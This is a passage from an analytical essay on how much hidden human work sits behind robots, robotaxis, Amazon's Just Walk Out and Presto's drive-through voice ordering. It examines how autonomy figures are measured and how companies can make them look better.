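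The study of self-checkout by Moradi and colleagues is also about what happens to workers, though its findings are closer to the sceptics' view. They interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 American states. One store manager had asked for a third employee, and when the self-checkout machine arrived the general manager joked, "Here's your third employee." Yet most of the cashiers worried less about losing their jobs than about how the jobs had changed. Instead of serving one customer at a time, an attendant now watched four or more machines and met customers only when something had gone wrong, often when the customers were already angry or suspected of theft. Shoppers took small baskets to the machines, so the staffed tills got the heaviest loads.

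An operator who looks after fifty robots has much the same job, made up entirely of cases the machines can't handle. But the cashiers weren't training anything to replace them, since shoppers now did the scanning. Moradi and colleagues note that they mostly spoke to people who still had the job, so their sample largely leaves out anyone the machines had pushed out.

### If people are always needed, nobody is being replaced

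Labour critics and sceptics often quote each other with approval, and Moradi and colleagues draw on both, but the two accounts can't both be right about the same job. If new exceptions keep arriving and only people can deal with them, the operators in Manila are not training their replacements. If the recordings do allow the company to close the Manila office, then the exceptions there ran out or became rare enough to ignore.

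Vertesi and colleagues are aware that they differ from Gray and Suri, who say hidden work exists because people fill the gaps that the technology's limits leave. Vertesi's group holds that a company like Uber uses people on purpose, to build the service its machines will later take over. Yet in their conclusion they agree with Gray and Suri that automation will keep needing "armies of human workers", and they decline to predict how it will turn out.

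They can hold both positions because pre-automation, as they define it, is a plan, and a plan can hurt people even if it fails. A driver who borrowed money to buy a car for Uber work still owes it after Uber has sold its self-driving unit. This is a fair point about risk, but whether the human share of the work falls or holds steady is not evidence for or against a claim about what companies intend. The stronger claim, that operators are being used to abolish their own jobs, does depend on what happens next.

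Casilli's reversal offers another answer, in which the work continues but someone else does it. That describes a shop assistant in Tokyo fairly well, since someone in Manila now does part of the job. It would apply to the operator in Manila only if the company found someone cheaper still.

Growth can hide the conflict for a while. If a company halves the help that each robot needs and triples the number of robots, it needs 50% more operators. A builder can point to the drop in help per robot and a sceptic can point to the extra staff, while the labour critic's warning will look premature. Once the company has no more shops to expand into, any further fall in help per robot cuts operators' hours, and the warning may come true.

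### What each side would have to concede

Builders justify remote work as a temporary stage. If people were still doing the same share of a product's work after several years of recording and retraining, builders would have to accept that the operators are a permanent part of the product and belong in its costs and its description. They could still say that the next model will be different, but that would become harder to believe with each year the share didn't fall.

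The sceptics' view is harder to test. Suppose a company withdrew its operators and its shops kept working normally through new products and new layouts. Sceptics could reply that the work had moved to labellers or testers elsewhere, as Ansari and colleagues' model of lasting human input would suggest. They might be right, but they would have to say where those people were and roughly how many there were, because otherwise no outcome could count against their view. They would also have to admit that the last mile of that product had ended.

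If operators' jobs lasted and their pay rose, the labour critics would have to drop the charge of replacement, though they could keep their complaint about who owns the recordings. That complaint would also weaken if the recordings turned out to matter little. The phone-packaging robots made their final gains without any new corrections, and Physical Intelligence improved its T-shirt folding from marked attempts alone. But operators could fairly claim credit for bringing the phone-packaging robots to the point where they could learn from each other.

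Which side is right depends first on how one measures autonomy. *Training in Deployment* treats lighter supervision as a smaller burden on people and says that it does not measure how well the robot performs alone. A company that cites lighter supervision as evidence that its robot performs well alone can announce progress that a sceptic has good reason to doubt. Once the measure is fixed, the next question is how the human share of the work in the same product changes over several years. What happens to the jobs has to be measured separately, by the number of workers and their pay.

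The builders' argument does not require companies to hide the operators, because a robot learns just as much from an operator whom customers know about. The harm done by hiding them is therefore a separate question. According to Santa Clara University's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*, Irina Raicu, who directs the university's internet ethics programme, told Scientific American that hiding the human work "falsely inflates the value" of what a company is selling. She also sees a rush to sell things before they work as advertised. Vora and Atanasoski (2026), in *AI’s AURA*, recall a Tesla event in October 2024 at which humanoid robots served cocktails and chatted with guests. Within days, news broke that people had been operating them. Vora and Atanasoski think that such displays, which Cheon and Shin call staged autonomy in their work on robots in Seoul, make an automated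 future look inevitable. Just Tech adds that, as a result, money goes to more machines instead of to the people who make the machines look capable. Testing these claims would require knowing what customers, investors and operators believed at the time, and what they would have done differently had they known.

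## How to measure autonomy when people step in

A company can measure the human share of a product's work by counting tasks, minutes, decisions or staff, and each count gives a different share for the same machines on the same day.

### One service, several answers

An invented service has five machines that each work ten hours a day. Together they do 1,000 three-minute tasks a day, or 50 machine-hours of work. The one remote operator on duty steps in on 100 of those tasks, for 1.5 minutes each, and nobody on site touches the machines. Each task involves 20 choices, such as which item to pick up next, and the operator makes two of them when stepping in. When the company tests the machines without the operator, 940 of the 1,000 tasks succeed, because 40 of the 100 that normally get help turn out not to need it.

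| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks untouched | 900 of 1,000 tasks | 90% |
| Share of time without a person | 2,850 of 3,000 minutes | 95% |
| Interventions per machine-hour | 100 in 50 hours | 2 |
| Operator ratio | 5 machines, 1 operator | 5 |
| Share of decisions made by people | 200 of 20,000 choices | 1% |
| Success with operators switched off | 940 of 1,000 tasks | 94% |
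| Share of tasks without on-site staff | 1,000 of 1,000 tasks | 100% |

The company could advertise the service as 90%, 94%, 95%, 99% or 100% autonomous without telling a lie.

The share of tasks untouched is closest to what a customer would mean by "automatic", but it counts a two-second click the same as a complete takeover. It also depends on where one task ends and the next begins. If the company split each three-minute task into ten, and the operator's help fell within one of the ten, the same day would contain 10,000 tasks with 100 of them helped, and the share untouched would rise from 90% to 99%.

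The share of time without a person reflects how long the help lasts, but not how long the operator waits between calls. The operator helps for two and a half hours and is paid for ten. The measure also counts the time a machine stands idle until somebody answers as time without a person. If every call for help began with a three-minute wait, the day's total would grow to 3,300 minutes, and the score would improve from 95% to 95.5%.

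To count interventions, a company needs a rule for when one begins, and these rules differ. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told a Senate inquiry that it starts recording a session when a specialist opens the remote assistance software. Waymo told the same inquiry that its cars keep working on a problem after asking for help, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Counting its requests would therefore give a much higher total than counting its agents' answers. The rate also depends on whether it is measured by distance or by time. A car that calls once every five miles calls twice an hour in city traffic at 10 miles an hour, and twelve times an hour on a motorway at 60.

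Decisions have no natural unit. The invented service has 20 choices per task only because I counted each item to pick up as one choice. A policy that sends ten commands a second sends 1,800 in three minutes. If each command counts as a decision, an operator's one click is a tiny fraction of the work, even if it determines whether the task succeeds.

Running a machine without its remote operators is the closest test of whether it can work alone, but failures during the test can be disruptive. A shelf robot that fails without help might drop a can. Companies say a robotaxi that loses its link to the operators should pull over or stop safely, so a trial might show that the service was no more dangerous without them but left cars standing in the road. Motional, another robotaxi company, sends staff to a car when remote help cannot resolve the problem.

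Every measure in the table also assumes that the help is correct. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. That car might have done better in a test without remote operators.

### When somebody is watching

Now suppose that operators watch half of the invented service's 1,000 tasks live, ready to step in. The machines perform as before, and operators still help with 100 tasks, half of them watched and half unwatched. The company could call the service 100% unsupervised because nobody is on site, 90% because nobody stepped into 900 of the tasks, or 50% because nobody watched half of them. If "unsupervised" means that nobody watched or helped, the figure is 45%.

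Watching also takes far more time than helping. If each person watches one machine, watching 500 tasks takes 25 hours, while the help given across all 1,000 tasks takes two and a half. Even someone watching five screens at once would spend five hours, twice as long as the operators spend helping.

The company can use the watched tasks to check the others. Suppose it chose the watched half at random, and 60 of the 100 interventions happened there. The other 40 happened in the unwatched half, where operators learn of a problem only if the machine asks for help. About 20 unwatched tasks may have gone wrong without anyone noticing and been counted among the 900 "untouched" successes. Or the watchers may have stepped in about 20 times when they didn't need to. The company could find out which by checking the results of the unwatched tasks afterwards.

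Robotaxi companies differ on whether their staff monitor cars that haven't asked for help. Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, told the Senate inquiry that its staff monitor the cars in its fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car asks for help. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles and only answer requests. Yet Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the same agents as "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis, which would suggest to a passenger that they do monitor the cars.

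### How many operators a fleet needs

The measures meet in a formula for staffing:

operators needed = machines × interventions per machine-hour × hours per intervention ÷ share of the operator's time in use

In the invented service, 5 machines × 2 interventions per hour × 0.025 hours per intervention = 0.25, so the single operator is busy for a quarter of the shift. With 100 machines working at once, the company would need five people helping at any time, on average. To keep operators busy half the time, it would need ten on each shift.

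An AI product's operators cannot be busy all the time, because requests arrive unevenly. If requests arrive at random, about 4% would have to wait with ten operators and about 59% with six, according to the standard queueing formula.

Demand for help is steadier in a larger fleet, so each operator can cover more machines. Suppose the company grows again, to 1,000 machines, each needing as much help as before. By the same formula, 64 operators would be enough to keep the share of waiting requests at about 4%. The operator ratio would rise from 10 to almost 16 machines per operator, even though no machine had improved. A related term in robotics is "fan-out", which Hoque and colleagues define as the number of robots that people can control. A company may employ more operators than its fan-out requires, or fewer if it lets the machines wait.

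In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) treat a support centre for driverless cars as a queue of this kind. In one of their schemes, a car that detects trouble ahead sends its situation to the centre, software simulates several ways the scene could develop, and a different person responds to each one before the car arrives. A single request then briefly occupies several people, so the formula needs another factor, the number of people per request. Daw and colleagues still find remote support substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

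Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, published enough in 2023 to check the formula against a real fleet. According to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, remote assistants were in session for 2% to 4% of the time the cars were on the road, and there was one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Multiplying the two ranges gives the share of time each assistant was in session, between 30% and 80%. That is consistent with the company's statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*, that staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds. Using the midpoints of the reported ranges, and assuming the cars averaged 12 miles an hour, a car needed help every four and a half miles, or about every 22 minutes, and was in session for 3% of that time, or about 40 seconds.

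DSHR's Blog (2023) puts the Cruise service's staffing at 1.5 workers per car, more than twenty times the number of remote assistants per car. A figure that high must include people doing other jobs, so anyone who quotes it as the human share of the driving is counting those people as drivers.

An error in the intervention rate produces a proportional error in the formula's result. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators, working shifts, could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed that a car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. Americans' vehicles run for about 101 billion hours a year, so roughly 11.5 million are in use at an average moment, and under Goodall's assumption about 2,400 people would be helping them. But the 397-hour figure is based on how often Waymo's test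 cars in California switched out of self-driving mode in 2018, not how often cars ask for advice. At Cruise's rate of 2% to 4% of car time, between 230,000 and 460,000 people would be helping at an average moment.

### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, but this ratio is not by itself a reliable measure of how well the cars drive.

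The staffing ratio does set an upper limit on how much of the time cars can be getting help. If each agent helps one car at a time, 70 agents can help at most 70 of the 3,000 cars at any moment, or about 2.3% of car-time. The limit would be about twice as high if half the fleet were parked or charging. It would be somewhat lower for ordinary advice, because the 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

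We can't infer much about how often agents help cars from a limit on their total time, because the number of sessions also depends on how long each one lasts. If sessions last 30 seconds, an agent working without breaks could handle 120 an hour, and 70 agents could handle 8,400, or 2.8 per car per hour. With ten-second sessions, the maximum would be 8.4 per car per hour, and with five-minute sessions, it would be about one per car every three and a half hours.

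The same calculation works for distance. Waymo's cars drive a little over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour on average. At the maximum of 8,400 sessions an hour, agents could advise a car every 2.8 miles, which is more often than Cruise's staff did, but there is no evidence that they do. Agents may spend most of their shifts waiting, as people who must answer within seconds usually do, and the true rate could be a hundredth of the maximum. The published ratio is consistent with either rate.

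Waymo could settle the matter by disclosing how frequent requests are, but it treats that figure as confidential. It told the Senate inquiry that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but gave no number. The ceiling is now hard to update because Waymo does not disclose enough about its fleet. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) notes that the company was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September and was not disclosing exact fleet sizes or the number of cars in service.

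### How a figure improves when the machine does not

The simplest way to make an autonomy figure look better is to change its unit. For robotaxis, a convenient unit is distance, because it can include miles driven without passengers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Suppose a car needed help only while carrying passengers, once every five miles. Counting the empty miles too would raise the average distance between interventions to almost ten miles, though passengers would see no difference.

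Easy work has a similar effect. Suppose a robot needs help with 5% of tasks in tidy new shops and 25% in cramped old ones. A company with equal numbers of each reports 15%. If it expands until 90% of its shops are tidy new ones, it reports 7%, though the robots are no better than before. This kind of expansion isn't necessarily meant to mislead, since a sensible company starts where its product works best, but anyone reading the trend needs to know which shops it includes.

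Shares of interventions are even harder to interpret, because the share from one cause can fall whether the total rises or falls. Motional told the Senate inquiry that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that the figure is now about 6%. The company presented this as a measurable improvement, and it may well be one. Suppose there were 100 interactions in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the number of other interactions stayed at ten, the total has fallen to about 11. If the number about obstacles stayed at 90, the total has risen to 1,500.

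Companies can also have people help before a failure occurs. Cruise's spokesperson said its cars often opened a remote assistance session before they were certain they would need one, such as when construction blocked the planned path. Counting only rescues would leave out these sessions, while counting every session would make the car look more dependent on people than it was. Presto's "non-intervention" rate for drive-through orders similarly depends on what counts as an intervention.

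Intervention counts also fall if the machine asks for help less often. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless vehicles, told AutoVision News in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for remote assistance may be a cost problem for a company but are not a safety problem. The dangerous car is one that misreads a situation, doesn't detect its error and so doesn't call for help. Raising the level of uncertainty at which a car calls for help would improve every intervention count in the table above, but it could make the car less safe.

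### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, the best-known public statistics on self-driving cars came from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). From 2014 the state required companies testing these cars to report every year how often they "disengaged", meaning how often the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. Many people divided miles by disengagements to rank the companies, but California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) warns that the department did not design the reports for comparing companies.

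California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that companies had to report any deactivation of self-driving mode, including routine and precautionary ones. One fault of these reports was that a company whose safety drivers took over at the first sign of doubt would look worse than one whose drivers waited to see what happened. The department concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

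The reports were even less useful as a measure of remote help. They covered testing permits but not permits for commercial services, so a car stopped appearing in them once customers began to pay for it. A car also stays in self-driving mode while it gets remote advice, so Cruise's cars could open a remote session every four or five miles without a single disengagement. Researchers sometimes treated disengagements and remote help as the same thing anyway. Daw and colleagues define a disengagement as a moment when a car needs human help, and Goodall's staffing estimate depends on the same assumption.

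New rules, adopted in April 2026, replace disengagements with narrower events. Companies will report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, along with collisions and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The proposal defines hard braking as losing at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more. Two companies can use this definition to count the same events, which they could not do with "other concern".

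None of these events is a remote assistance session. The closest is the immobilised driverless car, a category that includes cases remote advice failed to fix but not those it fixed. The new list may well be better for judging safety, which is the department's job. The car makers had lobbied to replace disengagements with the system-failure measure, and they also avoided having to publish how often their staff help.

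### What the levels leave out

People often describe self-driving cars by level, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). The levels come from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. At level 4, which covers today's robotaxis, the software does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped district, and must bring the car to a safe stop if something goes wrong.

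*Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) explains how the standard treats remote help. Only cars at levels 4 and 5 can receive remote assistance, while remote driving (teleoperation) belongs to levels 1 and 2. So a level 4 car that gets advice stays at level 4, but one that a person has to steer remotely drops to level 1 or 2 until the software takes over again.

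The line between remote assistance and remote driving is blurred in places. Bogdoll and colleagues note that classifying an object is part of driving under the standard, so a remote assistant strictly cannot do it for the car, although several companies list it among their assistants' tasks. On that reading, a person who tells a car that the lorry ahead is parked is doing some of the driving. Tesla told the Senate inquiry that its operators may, as a last resort, drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour, which is plainly remote driving.

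A car's level of automation doesn't show how much help it gets. A car that asks for advice every minute and one that asks once a year are both at level 4. The industry's guidance on remote assistance, published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), also leaves out the amount of help. In 2025 an outside auditor checked Waymo's programme against this guidance, including whether its agents were assisting the cars and not driving them. The audit confirmed the kind of help the agents give but did not measure how much they give.

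Robots have no agreed levels of autonomy. ISO 8373, the international standard that defines robot terms, has little guidance on assessing autonomy, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*. *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), from the same think tank, proposes grading a robot's autonomy separately from its body shape. That would at least keep a humanoid from seeming more autonomous than a wheeled robot just because it looks human.

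Other proposals grade the software. A scheme published in The Robot Report in 2026 sorts robots by how they generate behaviour and, by design, leaves out how attentive a human operator is. Teleoperated robots are at level 0 and robots that learned by imitation are at level 1. A robot trained on operators' recordings would stay at level 1 whether people rescued it fifty times a day or never. The *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, scores humanoid robots from 0 to 4 on each of many abilities, such as grasping and planning. It should help a factory decide whether a robot suits a job, but a buyer would still have to ask how many people the seller employs to keep the robot working.

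Burmeister's *Levels of Autonomy for Robots*, a personal web page with no official standing, does account for people in its scale. A robot's level depends on where the operator is and on the time between interventions, which is five minutes at level 1, an hour at level 2 and eight hours at level 3. These two criteria are hard to combine for the invented service. Its machines go half an hour between interventions on average, which puts them between levels 1 and 2, but one distant operator looks after all five, which sounds like level 3.

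### Numbers that would allow comparison

No single figure in the table would be enough, but a company could publish a short list that covered most of the gaps:

- tasks attempted and tasks completed correctly, with a definition of a task that stays the same from year to year
- machine-hours in service, and the sites or routes where the machines worked
- interventions per 100 tasks and per machine-hour, with teleoperation, remote assistance and remote review counted separately, and with help given before a failure included
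- paid operator-hours per machine-hour, including time spent watching and waiting
- rescues by staff on site
- the success rate on a sample of tasks with the operators kept out

Paid operator-hours are the hardest measure to misrepresent, because the company has to pay for them however it describes the work. In the invented service they come to 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2 per machine-hour. At 100 machines with ten operators the figure is 0.1, and at 1,000 machines with 64 operators it is 0.064. A reader also needs the intervention rate, which stays at 2 throughout, to see that this fall comes entirely from scale and not from any improvement in the machines.

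The sample of tasks run without operators does not need to be large. If 188 of 200 randomly chosen tasks succeed, the success rate is 94%, give or take about three percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a change from 80% to 94%, but not to distinguish 94% from 96%. A company that restocks shelves could run such a test every month. A robotaxi company could not reasonably leave a stuck car in traffic to measure this, but it could record what the software was about to do when an operator's advice arrived and count how often the advice changed it.

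May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, refused to give the Senate inquiry its intervention rate partly on the ground that such numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". That is a fair objection to comparing different products. Two interventions an hour could mean two wrong drinks on a shelf or two cars stuck at a junction, and a shop robot meets fewer surprises in an hour than a car does in a city. Return on human effort, the score that Hoque and colleagues devised, has the same weakness, because points for turning a cube can't be converted into points for walking. A ranking of a drive-through, a taxi and a laundry robot by either measure would mostly reflect how difficult their jobs are.

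The objection is much weaker when a product is compared with itself over time. May Mobility also argued that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves, which is a reason to date the figure. If the same company publishes the same list for the same sites two years in a row, a reader can see whether people are doing less of the work, and whether the machines have improved or the company has found easier customers.

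## Checkout-free shops and drive-through ordering: whether remote review declined

Amazon's checkout-free system, Just Walk Out, has served customers since 2018, but Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice-president who helped invent it, told Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, that the company does not share the percentage of receipts that people review. Any assessment of whether people now do less of the work has to rely on one disputed figure for 2022, executives' remarks and Amazon's descriptions of how the software has changed.

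### How the system writes a receipt

A shopper presents a bank card at the gate, and the software links it to a temporary numeric code for that visit. Ceiling cameras then follow the shopper around the store. According to Amazon (2023), the software needs only the positions of the shopper and their hands, and it collects no biometric information.

The software also has a three-dimensional map of the shop, divided into areas that each hold one product. When a hand enters an area, the software has to work out what the shopper took, if anything, how many they took and whether they put any back. Weight sensors in the shelves help with small things such as chewing gum, which a hand can hide from the cameras.

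Until 2024, a chain of models answered these questions one after another. If each of four models were right 98% of the time (an invented rate), all four would be right only about 92% of the time. Jon Jenkins, the Amazon vice-president in charge of Just Walk Out, told VentureBeat that the chain was slower, less accurate and more costly than the single model that replaced it. The new model takes in the camera pictures, shelf weights, floor plan and product images together and produces the whole receipt at once.

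### When a person checks

A model of this kind can attach a level of confidence to each answer. *Proactive resolution of event information* (Camp, Famularo and colleagues, 2021), a patent that lists Kumar among its inventors, describes software that tries to identify the person, the item and the action in each event. If it cannot determine all three with high confidence, it sends the event to an employee to resolve. Shops need not follow the patent's design, but Kumar's account to Del Rey matches it closely.

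Suppose a shopper reaches between two rows of similar cans while another customer's arm blocks the nearest camera. The software might assign a 60% probability to lemonade and 40% to lime soda, which is too uncertain to charge for. A reviewer watches the recording and enters lime soda, which settles the bill and labels a case the software couldn't identify with confidence.

Kumar said that staff also study cases that only just passed the confidence threshold, to learn what would have made the software more confident. They check a sample of other visits for accuracy because a system "can't audit itself". When Amazon was building its large shops, staff labelled many visits, ran the algorithms, looked for gaps and then labelled more visits of the missing kind.

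Reviewers did not need to watch shoppers live. Fortune (2024) reported that receipts arrived between a few minutes and a few hours after the customer left, which gave reviewers time to work from recordings. But the delay does not prove that a person checked a given receipt. Amazon says the older software could also take time to reach a confident answer in unusual situations, such as when a fogged freezer door blocked the view.

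The training data includes people's corrections and millions of artificial images and video clips of shoppers, which Amazon's researchers generated partly to cover situations the cameras had seldom recorded. Amazon's *Enhancing Just Walk Out technology with multi-modal AI* (2024) reports that software now picks out difficult shopping visits and attaches most kinds of label automatically, with "minimal manual intervention".

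Amazon has used people in a similar way in its warehouses, where cameras register the location of products and flag workers' errors. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) interviewed 21 people who reviewed videos for the company.

### Seven hundred reviews per thousand sales

The figures for Amazon's reviewers in India come from a May 2023 story in The Information. As American Kahani quotes it, the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against an internal target of fewer than 50. A later summary, *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, gives the target as 20 to 50 and adds that Amazon improved the system more slowly than it expected.

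The Information relied partly on an unnamed source. Amazon contested the figure of more than 1,000 workers in India but acknowledged that its staff there label footage and validate some transactions. Kumar told Del Rey that the figure of 700 "sounds high" but did not offer a lower one. He confirmed that staff had labelled "a significant portion" of early transactions in the large shops.

Seven hundred reviews per 1,000 sales could mean that people reviewed fewer than 70% of sales, the share many articles reported, because a big shopping trip could need several reviews. If each reviewed sale needed two reviews on average, people would have looked at 35% of sales.

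It also matters whether those reviews settled customers' bills or only produced training data. Kumar said that the heavy labelling did not happen while the system was generating the receipt. If he is right, most bills would have gone out without it. The target of 50 reviews per 1,000 sales gives some reason to doubt this. A company would want to limit the number of sales that its software can't settle alone, but it would have little reason to cap training examples that it needs. Amazon might still have set the cap to control labelling costs, so the target is not conclusive.

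Either way, Amazon was far from its goal. It would have had to cut reviews from 700 per 1,000 sales by a factor of 14 to reach 50, or by a factor of 35 to reach 20.

### How an old figure went viral

The 2023 story attracted little notice until April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing Just Walk Out from its large American grocery shops and websites revived the story's figures to explain why. Pixel Envy quotes Gizmodo's version, in which Amazon had moved the cashiers off-site and "they watched you as you shopped". That version presented a mid-2022 figure as current and described work on recordings as live surveillance. Theo Wayt, who wrote the original story, then published a second piece in The Information about how online media had distorted the first.

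Some of Amazon's replies were also inaccurate. Amazon (2024) denied that staff watch live video to generate receipts, which fits the other evidence. But in Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out*, Jenkins said that claims of extensive human intervention, including the estimate of 1,000 people in India, had "no factual basis". Amazon had already acknowledged the Indian team, though not its size, and about two weeks later Kumar described the heavy labelling of early visits.

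By that summer, coverage had shifted the other way. GeekWire wrote that people had annotated data to train the AI but that the technology works autonomously. That leaves out the receipts that, according to Kumar, people review before the customer gets them. He called these a very small percentage, and Amazon has not given a figure.

### The shops closed and the system spread

The cost of the hidden reviewers probably didn't make the system fail, though many readers concluded in 2024 that it had. As a rough estimate, if a review took two minutes and the reviewer earned $3 an hour, each review would cost 10 cents in wages. At 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, that would be 7 cents per sale. Amazon also had much larger expenses. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, training the models took 2,000 technologists, and training and running them cost hundreds of millions of dollars in cloud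 computing.

Kumar gave other reasons. People doing a weekly shop want to see a running total and know whether their coupons have worked, and with Just Walk Out they could see neither until the receipt arrived. The cost of Just Walk Out also grows with the floor area its cameras must cover. Amazon replaced it in those shops with Dash Carts, trolleys with a scanner and a screen, whose cost grows with the number of shoppers.

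An Amazon spokesman gave Del Rey another reason: Amazon was changing the layout and product range of its Fresh grocery shops, which would have required significant retraining of Just Walk Out. This fits Casilli's argument that a changing world keeps creating work for people. Amazon says the model it introduced a few months later can cope when a shop rearranges its shelves, but it has published no test results showing how much retraining this saves.

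In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Go and Fresh shops. Newser's *Amazon Gives Up on Its Go, Fresh Stores* (2026) reported 57 Fresh and 15 Go shops, while Fortune (2026) reported 14 Go shops. Most closed by February 1, according to VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail*, and those in California stayed open longer to meet state requirements. Amazon said it had not found the right economic model for expanding the shops.

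Amazon still sells the checkout system to other companies. The system was in about 85 outside sites in 2023 and 140 in April 2024. In its closure announcement, updated in May 2026, Amazon reported more than 360 outside sites in five countries and more than 40 break rooms in its own North American warehouses. Amazon's undated page *What is Just Walk Out technology, and how does it work?* gives the number of outside sites as more than 375. Installations were continuing in the autumn of 2026, when VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) reported on one at a college.

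The software has also changed again. Amazon's *The Evolution of Just Walk Out technology* describes a model that uses only cameras and matches or exceeds the version that also used weight sensors. It handles ordinary purchases in a fast mode. For difficult ones, such as when a shopper repeatedly picks things up and puts them back, it switches to a slower mode that searches the footage, zooms in and counts again, much as a human reviewer does. Amazon does not say how many cases still go to a person after the slower mode.

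### Presto's invisible order-takers

Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold Presto Voice, a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The best account of the workers behind it is *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Presto agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

At first, from November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on software from another company, Hi Auto, which Presto described to investors as "our technology". Presto's executives knew that people supported Hi Auto's system to some extent, but did not know in detail how much.

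Presto began installing its own version in September 2022. Software converted the customer's speech into text, and an agent in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order. Software then read the confirmation aloud to the customer. An agent had to enter every order. This was more than remote review, because the software produced no order for anyone to correct.

In June 2023 Presto began testing a more advanced version at a few restaurants. It could complete some orders without an agent, but agents entered about 70% of orders. In December 2023 most restaurants using Presto's own technology still had the first version.

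But Presto told investors in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that the product eliminated human order taking. The company also reported that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed entirely by a worker in Manila could count as automated. In January 2023 an executive warned colleagues that Presto was advertising more than 95% accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

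Even by Presto's own definition, the 95% figure was too high for most sites. In December 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation, the company disclosed that restaurants using its own technology had an average non-intervention rate of 85%. Only some reached 95%.

Counting both groups of workers gives a much lower figure. The share of orders that no person touched was zero on the first version and at most about 30% on the pilot version. If staff at the pilot restaurants stepped in at the average rate, they did so on 15% of orders, and some of those may have been orders that the software had taken alone. If all of them were, only 15% of orders would be left untouched.

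The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating securities law but did not fine it, and said it had taken the company's finances into account.

### The trial without remote agents

In 2024 Presto tried doing without the agents. Restaurant Dive reported that a version called Pure AI took orders itself and passed an order to a restaurant worker only when it detected that it could not complete it.

According to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Gee Lefevre, Presto's interim chief executive, said the agents stepped in too often, which limited the AI's ability to learn from unusual orders. The company warned restaurants that the new version would probably do worse at first and then improve quickly.

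This claim is plausible for some parts of the job. When an agent types an order from the customer's words, the record is as complete as a corrected receipt, even if the agent steps in early. But if an agent takes over before the software can ask "Did you want the large?", the record won't show how the customer would have answered. To learn which questions work, the software has to be allowed to ask them, even though this will sometimes confuse people. The robotics groups that ran some attempts with nobody allowed to step in had a similar reason.

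The argument cannot explain Presto's first version, though, because that software never tried to complete an order, leaving the agents no attempt to interrupt. Presto also had a financial reason to remove the agents, whether or not doing so helped the software learn. The change saved money, and the company had warned investors of "substantial doubt" about its future.

Lefevre said Pure AI was performing significantly better than the version with agents but declined to give exact numbers. Presto did not answer Restaurant Dive's question about how it had improved the technology enough to do without agents. Lefevre said the company had changed the software's confidence settings so that it would continue for longer before triggering a request for help. As with driverless cars, that change alone would reduce requests even if the software got no better at taking orders.

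Presto designed the trial to run without remote agents, so their share of the orders was zero. The total human share could have been any size, since restaurant workers now dealt with the failures.

The experiment ended too soon to settle the question. Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024 and filed to delist them the next month. The company had also been losing contracts for its tablet business, which brought in nearly 90% of its revenue, according to Restaurant Dive, so its stock market collapse is poor evidence of how well the voice system worked.

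### Duplex, at one moment in 2019

Google's Duplex, which phones restaurants to book tables, comes closer to a case in which software already did most of the work. Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) reports that a person in a call centre began about 25% of the calls, and that 15% required human intervention. Software therefore handled about 60% of calls alone if the 15% refers to all calls, or about 64% if it refers only to calls that the software began.

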